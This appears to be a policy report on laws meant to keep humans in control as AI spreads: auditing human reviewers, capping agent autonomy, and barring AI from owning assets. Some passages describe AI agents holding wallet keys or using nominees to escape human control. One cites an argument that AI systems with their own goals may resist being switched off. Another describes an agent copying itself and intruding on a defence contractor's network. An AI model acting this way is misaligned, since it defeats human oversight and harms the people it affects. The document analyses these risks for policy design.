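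An AI system can also shape a choice before the reviewer sees it. Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that much of the decision has been made once AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set a default. An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gives this view some support. It tested hiring and lending decisions with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. According to the European Commission (2025), where most of the researchers work, participants were as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. The choice of AI therefore affected who got the job or the loan, even though a professional made every final decision.

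### How a regulator could test reviewers

A regulator could examine logs of what reviewers do, plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, or have outsiders decide a sample of cases again. Logs are the easiest to collect because software can record how long each file was open and whether the reviewer changed the result. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says it expects organisations to log every override and the reasons for it.

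A low override rate could mean that reviewers have good reason to agree with the system or that they are deferring to it, so trends are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers take longer when an agent's work is more complex. They warn that employers could use the same data to monitor staff for other purposes, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, if an employer set a quota of overrides, staff could meet it by changing trivial details.

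Average review times can also hide neglect. In March 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. Most of the employers thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who studied the high-scoring candidates and rejected the rest after barely looking at them. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 strong candidates and five seconds on each of 180 weak ones averages over a minute per candidate. A regulator would need review times for each score band to notice the difference.

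A regulator can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true rate is roughly 50 to 70 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Narrowing that range to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors. A single reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true rate of anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, so a regulator could use this method to judge an agency but should be slow to punish an individual. A law requiring a 60 percent catch rate would have to specify whether the estimate or the bottom of the range must reach 60 percent.

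The test also has to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people use AI. Planted errors should be rare, because people who expect half the cases to be wrong, as in the trials with physicians in Pakistan, may pay more attention than they would at work. If one file in 100 were a test, a reviewer handling 520 files a month would see about five tests, and 19 reviewers would together see about 100.

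An agency that chose its own planted errors could make them easy to spot, such as a claimant born in the future. This matters because, in the dermatology results, physicians were far better at resisting wrong answers that no source seemed to support. The regulator should therefore choose the errors itself. Copying past mistakes would make them realistic, but an agency knows only about the mistakes that somebody caught. Managers could also warn staff that a test was under way, and staff could learn to recognise invented claimants by their missing records. Someone also has to stop any planted error that gets through, which is easy for a fictitious benefit claim and much harder in a working hospital.

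A regulator could avoid these artificial files by having real cases decided again. It would draw a sample and give it to competent outsiders, who would decide each case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. Comparing the outsiders' decisions with both gives estimates of *e*, *c* and *s*, but it takes a lot of work. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, the outsiders have to decide about 2,000 cases to find 100 wrong ones, which takes 500 hours at 15 minutes per case. If only 1 percent are wrong, it takes 2,500 hours. Outsiders also make mistakes and disagree about difficult cases, so at least some cases need two or three of them.

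The agency could still influence the result through what it puts in the file. If its software left out a doctor's letter, the outsider might make the same mistake as the reviewer, and both would look correct. To check for this, the regulator could ask some claimants what they submitted. It would also need to stop the outsiders from using the same AI model to save time, and to choose and pay them itself, since a firm that depends on the agency for its next contract has a reason to agree with it.

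A regulator should combine the methods, using logs to find suspicious teams, planted errors to test them, and a small re-decided sample to check that the planted errors resemble real ones. These methods would measure accuracy, but to learn whether reviewers influence outcomes, the regulator could also check how many of a sample of reviewers' refusals still stood three months later. The ICO reasonably recommends that organisations have a way to overturn a rogue reviewer's decisions, but a manager could use the same process to cancel refusals they disliked.

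The regulator could also ask for every objection reviewers made to the criteria themselves, and the changes the agency made in response. An agency could inflate its record of changes by inviting suggestions about the wording of its letters, so an inspector would have to read the objections the agency rejected.

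## Limits on AI autonomy in particular domains

Oversight mandates let AI do most of the work and require a person to check it. If the check is likely to be weak, a legislature can instead restrict what the AI may do. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such limits only in general terms. American states have already written some for therapy and health insurance, and governments have discussed them for nuclear and autonomous weapons.

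### Four forms of limit

A ban stops AI from performing a function at all. Illinois, for example, forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions, however accurate the software is. Such a ban doesn't weaken as AI improves, but people lose whatever the software would have done well.

Under a final-step rule, AI may prepare a decision, but a human must take the step that puts it into effect, such as signing the refusal of a claim. The rule costs little to apply and compliance is easy to check, but it works only if the signer rejects bad advice.

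A cap limits how much AI may do, or how fast, before a person reviews it. A benefits agency might let software suspend 50 payments a day and send any further cases to staff. The cap would have to cover the whole agency, since ten programs with separate caps of 50 could suspend 500. Unusually, a fixed cap increases the human share of the work as the total grows, so the agency would soon ask for a higher one. Legislators could cap AI agents' spending and trading in a similar way.

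A ceiling on autonomy restricts how independently an agent may work across a whole task. To write one, a legislature needs a scale.

### A scale of agent autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy:

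- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user asks.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly.
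- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability, so a company could build a highly capable agent and still have it work at level 2. If they are right, a limit on autonomy need not stop anyone from using the best models. They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

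*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) points out that the levels of driving automation show that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. The framework also adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for classifying companies' own agents. But other scales define the same numbers differently. At Feng and colleagues' level 3 the agent leads, whereas in a scale described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), level 3 means that human and AI collaborate as equals. A statute that capped agents at "level 3" would therefore have to include the definition it meant.

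A legislature that adopted Feng and colleagues' scale would also have to change the definition of a user. They count another AI agent as a user, which makes sense for engineers. But if a law did the same, an agent could consult its user before every step without involving a person.

Testing an agent's autonomy level is difficult too. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it passes. This test partly measures competence, so an agent that never asks for help but often fails could receive a lower level than its behaviour warrants.

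The autonomy level a certificate permits matters more than the certificate itself. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs none. A cap at level 4 would therefore add little to a final-step rule. A cap at level 2 would keep people practising the work and able to take it back, but would also give up most of the labour savings that make companies want agents.

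### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Governments most readily accept limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of these decisions. The next month, the US Congress passed a defence authorisation act with a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

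Neither text sets a penalty or gives anyone grounds to bring a case. The statute concerns the US government's own conduct, so enforcement falls to Congress and the military chain of command. The statement with China is a political commitment without inspectors.

A treaty would be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to tell the SS-20, a banned Soviet missile, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and none could show whether a president had weighed the evidence or simply followed a recommendation. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for networked command uses AI to make sense of incoming information for commanders, and it aims, among other things, to integrate nuclear command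 and control. People could still make the final decision while AI shaped the information they based it on.

The limit on AI control of nuclear weapons may still hold, because few leaders want to give up the power to start a nuclear war. Most limits on companies are different, because companies gain by handing work to AI. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation.

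Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where any state can block a decision. By the end of 2025, the talks had produced no treaty and no prohibition, enforcer or penalty specific to these weapons, though the ordinary laws of war still apply to whoever uses them.

Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement and to seek agreement on levels of autonomy. The ban would be hard to apply without the agreed levels. One operator might approve each target, while another approves "any armoured vehicle in this valley for the next six hours", and both could say that a human had authorised the attack. A software update might turn a weapon that needs approval for each target into one that needs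 only general approval, so inspecting the hardware would not reliably show which kind it was. Military competition gives every side a reason to exploit these gaps.

### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois enacted one of the first American bans on AI therapy. *Public Act 104-0054* forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

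The Act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions and mental states. The definition of a licensed professional appears to leave out physicians, so it is unclear how these restrictions apply to psychiatrists.

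The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. It can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. When the Act passed, IDFPR (2025) said it would fine every confirmed violation. But the Act does not define what counts as one violation. For an app with 50,000 users in Illinois, the maximum penalty would be $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation and $500 million if each user counts as a separate one.

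The department does not seem to have announced a case yet, but the Act has had some effect. Within days, Rinehart (2025) reported in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* that Ash Therapy, an AI therapy service, had blocked users in the state.

The ban is easiest to apply to companies that openly sell AI therapy. Rinehart asks what it means for ChatGPT, which is not presented as a therapist but is used as one by many people, and for meditation apps and mood journals. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A developer might therefore avoid the ban by relabeling a product, while users kept having the same conversations with it.

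Some states focus on whether an AI is presented as a professional. This is easier to prove than whether its replies were therapy, because an investigator can quickly check a licence number. According to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website, Tennessee only bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. In perhaps the closest thing to a test case, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service, in May 2026 over characters that claimed to be licensed professionals. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (Jaxon White, 2026) describes how a reporter then got chatbots on five other sites to give false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

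These differences make the bans hard to count. In October, Moen found four states that prohibit AI therapy without a licensed professional: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed seven states, including Tennessee.

The governor of Illinois said the Act would protect patients and also the jobs of qualified providers. Rinehart criticises the second aim as protectionism, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment might welcome it, since it keeps people doing work that a society would otherwise hand to machines. The burden falls on people who cannot find or afford a therapist. The Act may also face a constitutional challenge. Rinehart pointed to *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case then before the Supreme Court about whether states may restrict what counsellors say to clients.

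### Denial of health-insurance claims in California

California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, applies to health plans, certain insurers and the contractors that review claims for them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The prohibition doesn't mention approvals, but the next sentence reserves any determination of medical necessity for a professional, so it is a little unclear whether software may grant a request alone.

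The director of California's managed-care department enforces the rules for health plans, can impose a penalty for each failure, and must check compliance during periodic on-site surveys. The software must be open to inspection. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime, according to the bill's digest (California Legislature, 2025). No penalty under the AI provisions appears to have been made public.

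A clause on correspondence may be as effective as the prohibition. It requires a plan that refuses care to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and find out whether that person knows the case. A regulator could also count how many refusals name the same physician in a day and, if there were 400, ask how the physician had considered each patient's history.

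States cannot regulate the "self-insured" plans that many employers use, which leaves a large gap in the law, according to Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor quoted in KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. He added that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI's proposals. By April 2026 nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count that Digital Health Insights reported. Congress could override some of these laws. The Trump administration has recommended a federal AI policy that would displace many state laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

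### What makes a limit enforceable

The insurance rule is probably the easiest of the four to enforce, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the AI is. The state already licenses the companies and the physicians, so it knows whom to inspect and can threaten to revoke their licenses, a heavier penalty than a fine. Each refusal is a separate act recorded in a dated letter. The patient knows about it and has a reason to complain, so the regulator doesn't have to find every breach itself. Doctors also have their own professional standards and an interest in keeping the work.

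That interest can be a strength, because professional bodies will keep watching for breaches after legislators stop. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, a 2026 bill on AI in clinical care, and social workers backed the Illinois Act. But professional bodies may also defend rules that mainly protect their members' income.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a much wider range of activities, including how companies set strategy and how states write laws and police their citizens. These activities lack several of the features that help an insurance regulator.

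| Domain | Few or licensed actors | Discrete act | Someone likely to complain | Professional body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance denials | Yes | A written refusal | The patient | Yes |
| AI therapy | Clinicians, but not app makers | Hard to separate from ordinary conversation | Only if the client is unhappy | Yes |
| Nuclear use | A few governments | A launch order | Too late to help | Military command |
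| Autonomous weapons | Many armies and armed groups | Depends on how broadly a person approves targets | Rarely able to | Military command, where there is one |
| Policing | Public police forces | An arrest, but not the choice of where to patrol | The person arrested | In some countries |
| Drafting laws | One legislature | A vote, but not the drafting | Nobody in particular | Rarely |
| Corporate strategy | Millions of companies | Seldom | Nobody in particular | No |

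A requirement for human decisions would be easier to enforce in some parts of policing than in others. A law could require an officer to decide on each arrest, and the person arrested would have a strong reason to check whether one did. The choice of which streets to patrol also affects who gets arrested, but it produces no single decision to contest, and residents may never learn that software made the choice.

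Legislatures have few members and publish their votes, so a rule that only elected members may vote would be easy to enforce. But it would achieve very little if AI wrote the bills, summarised the objections and recommended the amendments. When a member votes for a 900-page bill based on an AI summary, nobody can identify themselves as the victim.

Corporate strategy has almost none of the features that would help limit AI autonomy. Directors need no licence, and a company can change course through hundreds of small choices about prices, products and suppliers. Shareholders may be the only people with both the information and the standing to object, but they will be pleased if AI raises profits.

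Legislators could fill some of these gaps by attaching limits to formal acts that companies and governments already perform, such as a board's approval of a merger or a police chief's annual deployment plan, and requiring a named person to explain the choice in public. This would cover some large decisions but not everyday ones. Licensing every company director would cover more, but it would be enormously intrusive for a speculative benefit. The most enforceable limits therefore tend to protect individuals from particular decisions, and do less to stop people from gradually losing influence over institutions.

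### When a person signs what AI has prepared

Even in a domain with all the helpful features, it is hard to define where a decision begins, because much of it takes shape long before anyone signs it. Suppose a doctor in California asks a health plan to pay for 30 days of inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke. The plan's software searches the patient's 900-page record and selects 12 pages. It ranks three options, with 10 days of care at the top, and drafts a letter giving the reasons. A physician at the plan reads the 12 pages, agrees and signs.

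The software left out a physiotherapist's note that the patient had fallen twice at home. The pages on the screen supported ten days, so the physician was not careless.

Most of the available wordings would allow this. The physician has given the "review and approval" that Illinois requires for treatment plans. A rule against decisions based "solely" on AI would not prevent it either, because the physician read part of the record and exercised some judgement. SB 1120 comes closer to prohibiting it because it requires the professional to consider the patient's history, but the health plan could argue that the 12 pages were the relevant history.

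California considered a stricter requirement in 2026 but weakened it before it became law. The April draft of AB 1979 would have required health facilities to ensure that a professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July, according to the Medical Board of California, the bill only required them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to do so. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the law signed on 30 September in the same weaker terms. A hospital could comply by giving clinicians access to the full record, whether or not they read it.

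Clinicians also need some protection if they are to override AI software. California's AB 2575, which CalMatters tracks, would have protected clinicians who did so. It would also have limited defendants' ability to escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that it would make the state's Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards.

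SB 947, an employment bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 and sent to the governor, has a broader test. It would cover employers who rely "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a human to "corroborate" the output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A health law that used the word "primarily" would probably cover the rehabilitation case. Corroboration might not help, because a second physician could read the same 12 pages and reach the same conclusion.

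A statute could instead regulate how the decision is prepared. A decision might count as a person's own only if they can search the whole record, have noted a provisional view before seeing any recommendation, and may choose a lawful option that the software did not list. This would weaken the influence of the ranking and the draft, but not of the selected evidence. The statute also could not sensibly require the physician to read everything, because 900 pages would take 15 hours at a minute a page.

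The treating doctor, rather than the health plan, could choose part of the evidence by marking up to ten pages that the reviewing physician had to read. The note about the falls would probably be among them. This rule would add about ten minutes to a case, and a regulator could check that the file contained the marked pages and that the physician had opened them. It would work less well for patients whose doctors were too busy to mark anything.

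For institutions that handle many similar cases, the law could also presume that AI made the decision whenever it selected the evidence and either ranked the options or drafted the reasons. The institution could rebut the presumption by planting errors or having cases decided again, to show that its reviewers depart from the software when it is wrong. This rule would extend the European court's "draws strongly" test to the preparation of a decision and put the burden of proof on the institution, which holds the data. The rule would suit an insurer with 200,000 claims better than a court, since a judge may decide only a handful of comparable cases a year. Courts also usually keep deliberations private, so a losing party could challenge the written reasons without ever learning who or what first proposed them.

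## Barring AI systems from owning assets

AI systems already cannot own anything, because only legal persons can hold property, and that category includes companies, cities and ships but not AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) found only one case of a country recognising an AI system as a person, and that case is doubtful. Saudi Arabia said in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but never published a document to confirm it. In 2025 a US appeals court held that an AI system could not hold the copyright to works it had created. Most of the restriction on ownership that Kulveit and colleagues recommend is therefore already in force, and a ban would mainly make that restriction harder to undo.

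Courts could recognise AI systems as legal persons because, on the dominant theory that Liebman describes, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, whether or not it has a body or mind. New Zealand has recognised a river as a person, and courts in a few countries have recognised animals as having rights. A statute can stop courts and agencies from doing the same for AI, although a later legislature could repeal it. A statute can also settle who owns what an AI system earns and who pays for the harm it does, and those clauses would matter immediately.

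### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is one of the most detailed drafts of a ban on AI systems owning assets. Claggett wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. The bill would also forbid marriage to an AI, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

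The personhood clause declares all AI systems "nonsentient" and denies them any form of legal personhood. A ban on AI systems owning assets doesn't need the declaration about sentience, since companies can own property without being sentient. A legislature also cannot determine by statute whether a future system will be able to suffer. Someone who takes that possibility seriously could support a limit on AI wealth and still reject this clause.

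The clause on company offices would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a business, and any such appointment would be void. Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires directors to be human, so the clause would change more for managers and for other kinds of business. A human board could still adopt whatever its software recommends.

Under the property clause, the law will not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The clause attributes everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

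The developer, deployer and operator may be three different parties. Suppose a dentist in Columbus subscribes to a brokerage's trading agent, which runs on an AI company's model, and the agent turns $20,000 into $300,000. The AI company developed the system, the brokerage deployed it and the dentist operated it. The bill does not rank them. Their contracts would usually settle who owns the money, but a creditor or a divorcing spouse might have good reason to dispute that.

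The bill's definition of AI makes this worse. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told legislators that the definition would cover spellcheckers. The property clause extends to assets "otherwise associated with" an AI system, so read literally, it might give the developer of a spellchecker a claim to a novel checked with that software.

The liability clauses name yet another set of parties. They hold the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, and define an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. Developers may also be liable for defects. One person could therefore keep an agent's profits while another paid for its mistakes. A clearer draft would attribute the assets to the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and hold that principal liable for any harm.

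Owners would also have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could affect people's welfare or property. This is probably the clause most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because it covers what owners do as well as what they own. But it would be enforced through negligence claims, which require that someone was harmed. If an agent managed a fortune well for 20 years without supervision, nobody would have grounds to sue.

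No agency enforces the property clause, and breaking it carries no fine. Limits on suing parent companies could weaken the liability clauses too. According to the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a parent company is liable only in certain circumstances, such as when someone deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

TechNet, a lobby group whose members include leading AI firms, opposes the bill, and Claggett has promised to tighten the definition of AI. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, a committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. The committee does not appear to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the 2025–26 session ends.

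### Laws in other states

Other states have passed shorter laws, none of which seems to contain anything like Ohio's rule on who gets an AI system's assets.

| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals and the environment |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting statutes, after legislators dropped an outright ban |
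| Utah | Enacted in 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code |
| Missouri | Rejected by a House committee in May 2026 | Would have denied that AI is a person and made users responsible for harm |
| Oklahoma | Pending in April 2026 | Would bar personhood for AI, animals and the environment |

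The newest law is Tennessee's, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists as Public Chapter 781. In Missouri, Senate Bill 1012 passed the Senate on 6 May 2026 but failed in the House committee on 12 May. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the committee that day that the bill would create an "untenable" liability regime (Bos, 2026, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*). The same committee voted 10 to 0 for a House version (Missouri House of Representatives, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*). That version defined the deployer, developer and end-user separately, which might have avoided some of Ohio's confusion, but it does not appear to have become law either.

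Economic influence was not the main concern of the legislators who first moved to deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor said the bill identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", but companies in Utah remain legal persons. Idaho's statute, as printed in Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023), expressly preserves the status of companies that the law recognised before July 2022. No state could sensibly remove that status, but keeping it means that an AI system can use property that a company owns.

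### Ways around a ban

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American law already allows software to control a company that has no human owners. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and resigns as its only member. The company remains a legal person and can keep its bank account. The model statute for LLCs dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern treats this as a default that the agreement can override.

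Other lawyers dispute that reading. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously enough to argue for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. Ohio's bill might not cover a memberless company, because the operating agreement need not appoint the program to any office. However, a court could decide that the program served in a "similar role" to a manager.

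A legislature could close this route by requiring every company to have at least one living human who ultimately owns or controls it, and dissolving companies that do not. Identifying those companies would be harder. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming do not require an LLC's founders to name its owners. The US Treasury has also exempted American-formed companies from a federal duty to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. If Congress restored that duty, a memberless company would have to leave the form blank, give false information or find a human to name.

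Trusts and foundations would be harder to regulate. A human trustee could hold shares under terms that require following an AI system's investment instructions. The system could not be the beneficiary, but some jurisdictions allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person, and the purpose might be to keep a certain system running. A foundation can have a board and no owners. A register of beneficial owners fits these arrangements poorly because there may be no person who benefits. It would be better to ask who can direct payments. The law could require each trust or foundation to name a human with the power to overrule the software, and to report how often that person used that power.

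An AI agent can also hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone or anything with the key can spend the coins without a bank's permission. Ohio's bill would attribute the coins to a responsible person, but that person may not have the key, in which case a court order to hand it over would be useless.

The bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. If the responsible person is dead or anonymous, someone the agent defrauded might therefore have nobody to sue, even if the wallet held millions and the agent would pay.

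The public ledgers of most cryptocurrencies show that coins have moved but not who or what moved them. An AI agent becomes easier to find when it exchanges coins for ordinary money or rents computing power, because the exchange or the data centre can demand the name of a human principal. A law could also require a second key, held by a person, for large payments. Neither measure would reach agents that pay only one another, so identifying those agents would remain a problem.

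Using a human nominee is the simplest way around a ban and probably the hardest to expose. The nominee owns the assets on paper and signs whatever the AI system proposes, perhaps for a fee. Investigators who suspect an ordinary nominee look for the hidden person who gets the money, but here there may be no such person. The ownership register is also correct, because the nominee is the legal owner and could take everything and leave. The arrangement lasts only as long as honesty, inertia or the fee keeps the nominee from doing so.

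Regulators could use that weakness by offering nominees a modest reward or an amnesty for confessing, which might persuade many to come forward because they would not be betraying a human partner. Regulators could also look for people who own hundreds of unrelated companies, and interview a sample of owners to see whether they know what their companies do. An owner who cannot say what a company sells may be a nominee, but may also be a wealthy person who does not follow the business closely. The law treats the two alike, and the difference may matter little for human influence.

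### Whether AI systems need to own anything

The most basic objection to a ban is that nobody has a commercial reason to let AI systems own assets. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, researcher Tom Davidson argues that competition rewards owners for letting AI systems make as much money as possible, with no oversight if necessary, but not for giving that money to the systems.

Davidson adds that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if the systems earned wages, companies could quickly build more computing power, and competition between systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax anything they earned above that. However, Davidson expects economic power to become concentrated among a small number of people. An ownership ban would not prevent this, because it would still allow a few families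 to own everything.

Davidson accepts that people might eventually give AI systems property out of sympathy. This possibility is the best argument for passing a ban early. Companies would lose very little from a ban now, since none of them needs AI ownership to compete, and a ban would be much harder to pass once many voters had AI companions they wanted to provide for. Whether an early ban would be wise or unjust depends on whether the companions' interests would matter morally by then.

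Kulveit replied to Davidson that institutions can collect income in people's names while those people have very little say over it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. English kings once influenced the duties and could spend the proceeds. The money is still collected in the king's name, but he no longer decides what the duties are or how the proceeds are spent. The example is better evidence that title and control can be separated than that power can be lost quietly, since English kings lost theirs partly through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

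Kulveit also pointed out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. This is already true, but people who can work can still earn money if they lose their savings. If people's only income came from capital, a single confiscation could leave them with nothing.

A person can own assets while an AI agent makes most of the decisions about them. Suppose an agent manages $40 million of someone's assets, which earn 8 percent a year, or $3.2 million. The owner spends $100,000 and never looks at the rest, so the agent decides where about 97 percent of the income goes. Davidson would answer that this is fine if the agent faithfully serves the owner's interests, much as people already let venture capitalists invest for them. The disagreement is then more about how far to trust the agent than about who owns the assets. It is also about whether an owner who never intervenes could still do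 so after 20 years.

### Writing a rule about control

If control of assets matters more than legal title, a legislature could regulate control directly. One version of Missouri's bill, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, would have barred AI systems from holding office in a company and denied them "final decision-making authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment", including corporate governance and the approval of material transactions. This would have covered the agent in the $40 million example if a company held the assets and the investments were large enough to be material.

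But this is another final-step rule, and the owner could comply by signing a monthly list of trades. The problem is worse here than in health insurance because the person signing also profits. An owner who refuses to sign a trade that would probably make money gives up that money without protecting anyone obvious, whereas a physician who refuses to sign a denial protects a patient.

A rule could require less human involvement than approval of each transaction but check compliance more strictly. For assets above some value, the law might require a named person who could stop the AI agent, withdraw the assets and give them to another manager without the agent's cooperation. That person might have to demonstrate this ability once a year by moving 1 percent of the assets to a different manager. The transfer would leave a dated record, and it would visibly fail if only the agent had the keys or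 the person didn't know how to make the transfer.

Such a rule would impose little burden, and it would not affect ordinary index funds and pensions as long as savers could withdraw their money or trustees could replace the manager. It would also expose most memberless companies and wallets held by AI agents. A cap on how many unrelated businesses one person could answer for would make it harder to hire a single nominee for thousands of them.

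The rule would preserve people's ability to intervene, though they may never use it. An owner who moved 1 percent every January and ignored the rest would comply. The ability still has some value, because an agent's developer would have to plan for the owner possibly leaving, and an owner who noticed something badly wrong could act. Requiring owners to exercise judgement as well would mean inspecting how people spend their own money, which few legislatures would want to do.

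### The case for giving AI systems property

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems should instead have the right to own property and make contracts, mainly to make people safer. They assume that developers may fail to prevent AI systems from having goals of their own. They reason that if such a system owns nothing and people can switch it off at will, it has little to lose by fighting them. If it could earn and keep money, it would gain more from continued trade than from conflict, and courts would have something to take away if it broke the law.

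The argument about sudden conflict is serious, but letting AI systems own assets could worsen a gradual loss of human influence. AI systems that kept their earnings could save nearly all of them, copy themselves cheaply and work without rest, so their share of wealth might grow for as long as peace lasted. Liebman mentions a related worry that billions of new rights-holders could drain resources and skew elections. A legislature would have to decide whether sudden conflict or gradual loss of influence was the greater danger.

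*How to Count AIs*, which Salib and Goldstein published with Yonathan Arbel in March 2026, proposes something closer to a compromise. It describes a person who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which system did it or for whom.

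Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its human owner would give an AI manager a cryptographic key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the key as the A-corp's act, so an injured person could trace it to the company and its owner. Owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

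The A-corp is also meant to influence the AI systems themselves. Whatever its goals, a system needs money and computing power, and it would risk losing both if its A-corp had to pay damages. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share their keys only with systems that have the same goals, and they expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. They favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they put in, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed, and think it may eventually be prudent to require anyone who deploys a capable agent to use an A-corp.

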